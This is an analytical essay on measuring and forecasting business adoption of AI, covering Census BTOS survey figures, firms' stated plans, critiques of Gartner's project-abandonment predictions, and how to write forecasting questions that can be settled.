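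Figures from late 2025 support the claim that measurement helps explain the gap between worker and firm rates of AI use, but they give less support to the claim about question wording. In that period, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, while about 10% of firms used AI under the old wording of the survey question, a gap of 31 points. The new wording raised the firm rate to 18%, which closed 8 points of the gap. Weighting firms by employment raises the rate to 32%, which closes another 14. Measurement therefore explains at least 22 of the 31 points, with more of that due to weighting than to wording.

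The remaining 9 points understate the mismatch, because an employment-weighted rate should be higher than the share of workers who use AI themselves.

The early papers also show how easily people confuse a low level with slow growth. Even under the old wording, the rate more than doubled, from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. Goldschlag points out that a business that needs AI to make what it sells uses the technology differently from one that has only automated its customer service. The old rates therefore remain relevant to forecasts of how AI will change production, even though they were a poor guide to how many firms used AI at all.

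### Planned and actual use

The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in the next six months, so anyone can compare these expectations with later results. Allen reports that about 9% expected to use it at the beginning of 2025, and that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that.

Over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau measured rates of 17% to 20% between December and early May, ending at 19.8% on 3 May, eight weeks before the half-year ended. If the rate then rose evenly to the early October figure of 24.6%, it was about 21.5% at the end of June, so the firms' plans were again about right.

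These percentages include firms that already use AI and expect to continue. Adding the 18% that already use AI to the 20% that expect to use it would count most users twice.

Two matches are encouraging, but they don't show that firms' plans contain information that the trend lacks. The rate in the first quarter of 2025 was about 7%. Four and a half months of growth at Poleg's 4.4 points a year would have brought it to 8.7% by the end of June, almost exactly what firms had planned. Poleg calculated that pace with later data, so a forecaster at the time could not have used the same number. Still, a simple trend line would probably have predicted the rate about as well as the plans did. Correctly predicting a turning point would be evidence that plans add information, but neither period had one.

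The matches are also weak evidence that individual firms followed their plans. Suppose that nine firms in 100 plan to use AI, and nine use it six months later. Four of the planners may have given up while four firms that hadn't planned to use AI started. The Bureau could check this, because it sends each business in the sample four or five questionnaires over a year.

Firms' expectations were less accurate in a later comparison. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months never exceeded 23%. By early October the actual rate was 24.6%, so firms had slightly underestimated their own use. The Bureau's figures on expectations in individual sectors allow a more detailed test. In May, for example, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI and roughly 39% expected to within six months.

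Survey respondents' plans may be less reliable for forecasting AI's effects than its use, since far more of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to cut jobs than later reported cuts.

### Scoring Gartner's predictions

A prediction is hard to score if only the organisation that made it publishes a result. Gartner (2024) predicted in July that at least 30% of generative AI projects would be abandoned after proof of concept by the end of 2025 because of poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs or unclear business value.

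Gartner's press release does not define "project" or "abandoned". It cites a survey of 822 business leaders, but that survey was about the benefits of generative AI, such as an average cost saving of 15.2%. Horwath HTL's *The GenAI abandonment landscape* nevertheless describes Gartner's prediction as based on those 822 leaders.

Gartner was using a higher number well before the deadline. The description of its webinar *The Top 10 Reasons Why GenAI Projects Fail* (2025), recorded in June 2025, says that "more than 50%" of generative AI projects fail. A later page on Gartner's website reports that at least 50% had been abandoned after proof of concept "by the end of last year", and gives the same four reasons as the prediction.

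The page gives no survey, sample or dates for the 50%. According to the page, Gartner "analyzed hundreds of GenAI implementations" to identify the main causes of failure, and the 50% may come from the same work. But if Gartner chose those cases in order to study failure, they can't show how common failure is. Gartner does publish such details for other results. Gartner (2026) found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put AI first, based on a survey of 1,303 respondents that ran from January to April and covered organisations with at least $50 million in revenue.

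The closest measure from outside Gartner is S&P Global's finding that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before production. This makes Gartner's prediction more believable but doesn't settle it, because an average across organisations can differ from the share of all projects that were scrapped. If one company scraps 20 of its 100 proofs of concept and another scraps 4 of 5, the average of their rates is 50%, but only 24 of the 105 projects, or 23%, were scrapped.

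Surveys that count firms are even less useful for this purpose. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. If each firm has seven projects and each project has a 10% chance of being abandoned, about 52% of firms will abandon at least one (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). A result like this is therefore compatible with a project abandonment rate far below 30%.

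It is also unclear whether an abandoned project has failed. Gartner (2025) expected companies to replace ambitious internal projects with ready-made products. A bank that drops its own chatbot after a trial and buys a better one has abandoned a project, but it still uses generative AI. In the same release, Gartner cited high failure rates in proofs of concept and forecast that spending on generative AI would grow by 76.4% in 2025.

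Gartner's prediction was probably right, because "at least 30%" covers every result from 30% to 100%. If Gartner meant 30% as its best guess, its later figure puts the error at 20 points or more. The forecast would be easier to judge if Gartner had given a probability. Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, which is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

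### Predictions that are still open

Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that over 40% of agentic AI projects would be cancelled by the end of 2027. That date is still a year away, so nobody can judge the prediction yet. The only survey in the release is a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agentic AI. In that poll, 19% reported significant investments. The poll did not cover cancellations.

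The release does not define which projects count as agentic. Gartner complained of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and other older products as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of thousands of vendors were genuine. If a company cancels a relabelled chatbot, people may disagree about whether that counts as a cancelled agentic project.

The projects' starting date matters just as much. Suppose companies begin 100 projects in 2025 and another 400 in 2027. By the end of 2027, they have cancelled 50 of the 2025 projects but have had time to cancel only 40 of the newer ones. The cancellation rate is then 50% for the projects begun in 2025 but 18% for all 500.

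Another prediction can be checked at the end of this month. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. But in the June release, it had predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. The August prediction gives a higher share and an earlier date. Gartner may have changed its mind, or it may not count every task-specific agent as agentic AI. Without definitions, two careful people could survey the same applications and disagree about whether either prediction came true.

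Analysts' forecasts have been hard to check before. techpartner.news' *Prediction affliction*, which looked back at analysts' forecasts around the start of 2016, found that one Gartner forecast about mobile devices was impossible to validate because the market was so large. One analyst it interviewed thought analysts had generally been right about cloud adoption.

### Predictions as products

Analyst firms sell predictions partly as a way for customers to think about what to buy, so they don't depend on accuracy alone. Pollock and Williams (2010) studied Gartner at conferences and among its customers for *The business of expectations*. They call such firms "promissory organizations", meaning businesses that routinely produce claims about the future and help to shape the markets they describe.

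Pollock and Williams distinguish three kinds of claim by how much influence they have and how carefully the analyst firm defends them. Classifications of technology can decide which suppliers a buyer considers. Rankings, such as Gartner's "Magic Quadrant" of vendors, are influential but disputed, and analysts work hard to defend them. Broad predictions are often what they call "visions let loose", which attract attention but have weaker and shorter-lived effects.

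Gartner's classifications influenced an English council that was buying software to manage its dealings with residents. Gartner's analysts did not know the council's favourite supplier, and one advised against it. The supplier replied that its product did not fit Gartner's categories. Another analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into its being unknown. By then some of the buyers had become sceptical, and the council dropped the supplier. Gartner's advice may not have been the only reason, but it clearly affected the discussion.

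Predictions were treated much more gently. At a conference, a Gartner analyst read his old forecasts to an audience of more than 200 and asked for a show of hands on whether they had come true. One, from 1996, was that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few people thought it had come true, even several years after the deadline. A few more raised their hands when he asked who had courses taught partly online. The audience laughed along, and Pollock and Williams suggest that such failed predictions may do little harm to a firm's reputation.

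Gartner's forecasts about abandoned projects resemble these "visions let loose", but they could change what buyers do. An executive who reads that 40% of agentic projects will be cancelled may cancel a struggling one sooner, which would help the prediction come true. Another may follow Gartner's advice on avoiding failure and save the project. If enough people do that, the advice will make the prediction wrong. Gartner's June 2025 release ends by referring clients to a report on how to avoid such failures, and the advice was still current in 2026. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), a Japanese news report, used the 40% to introduce an analyst's talk on choosing AI agents.

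There is no good estimate of how large such effects are. In *Hype not noise*, Pollock and Williams argue that analysts' charts influence when firms invest, and give generative AI as an example. Their evidence comes mainly from close observation of individual cases, which can show how influence works but not how many projects a prediction saves or ends. IT chiefs interviewed by Tech Monitor said they treated analysts' predictions with caution, though a prediction could help support a business case. Gartner told the same publication that its work goes through "rigorous" peer review. Reviewers can catch weak reasoning, but they can't supply a missing definition of "abandoned" after a prediction's deadline has passed.

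### Writing a question that can be settled

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus try to avoid these arguments by publishing the rules for settling a question before people answer it. Expert panels can do the same. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public.

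One of the panel's questions is about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. The betting site Manifold reused it in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*. A group of experts appointed by the institute will select the study that determines the answer, which will be "a future iteration of the St. Louis Fed study or a similar study". The panel's experts forecast 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

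This is much better than Gartner's wording, because it specifies the country, the unit, the dates and a preferred source. Hours are also more informative than a yes or no from each firm. The weak point is the phrase "a similar study", because studies of AI use can differ widely even when their subjects sound alike. If one study puts the share for 2027 at 6% and another at 12%, which forecasts count as accurate will depend on which study the experts choose.

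A substitute is useful if the original study ends, but forecasters then have to predict the choice of study as well as the use of AI, which may widen the spread of their answers. In *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, the Manifold market put only a 13% chance on the range from 15% to 20%, which contains the experts' forecast. It put 20% on "Other", presumably any share above 50%. Very few people had traded, so the odds are weak evidence of what forecasters generally believe. The institute could reduce the uncertainty by listing the acceptable substitutes in order and deciding in advance how to calculate the share of hours.

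Naming a single survey does not solve the problem if its method can change. Suppose a platform had asked in mid-2025 for the BTOS adoption rate at the end of the year. A good forecaster could have extended the trend and answered 11%. That would probably have been close under the old wording, but the questionnaire changed and the published rate was 18%, so the forecaster would have received a bad score for not predicting the change.

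A better question about adoption could read: "What percentage of US businesses will report having used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, averaged over the last four BTOS rounds that end in 2027?" It would need a few rules:

1. The Census Bureau's national estimates count, as first published, with every firm weighted as the Bureau normally does and not by employment.
2. A new name for AI, such as "Super Intelligence", does not affect the question.
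3. If the Bureau changes which uses, businesses or time period count, but also publishes results under the old method, the old method applies.
4. If it publishes no such results, or ends the survey, the organisers cancel the question.

Averaging four rounds follows Allen's practice. Cancelling a question wastes some effort but is fairer than scoring people against a number they were never asked to predict.

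Gartner's forecast would need similar changes before outsiders could check whether it came true. Researchers could draw 1,000 agentic AI projects at random from those that large American firms began in 2025, then count how many the firms had stopped by the end of 2027 without putting them into use. They would have to list the projects at the start and contact the firms again at the end. That would cost far more than issuing a press release, which helps explain why nobody seems to have done it.
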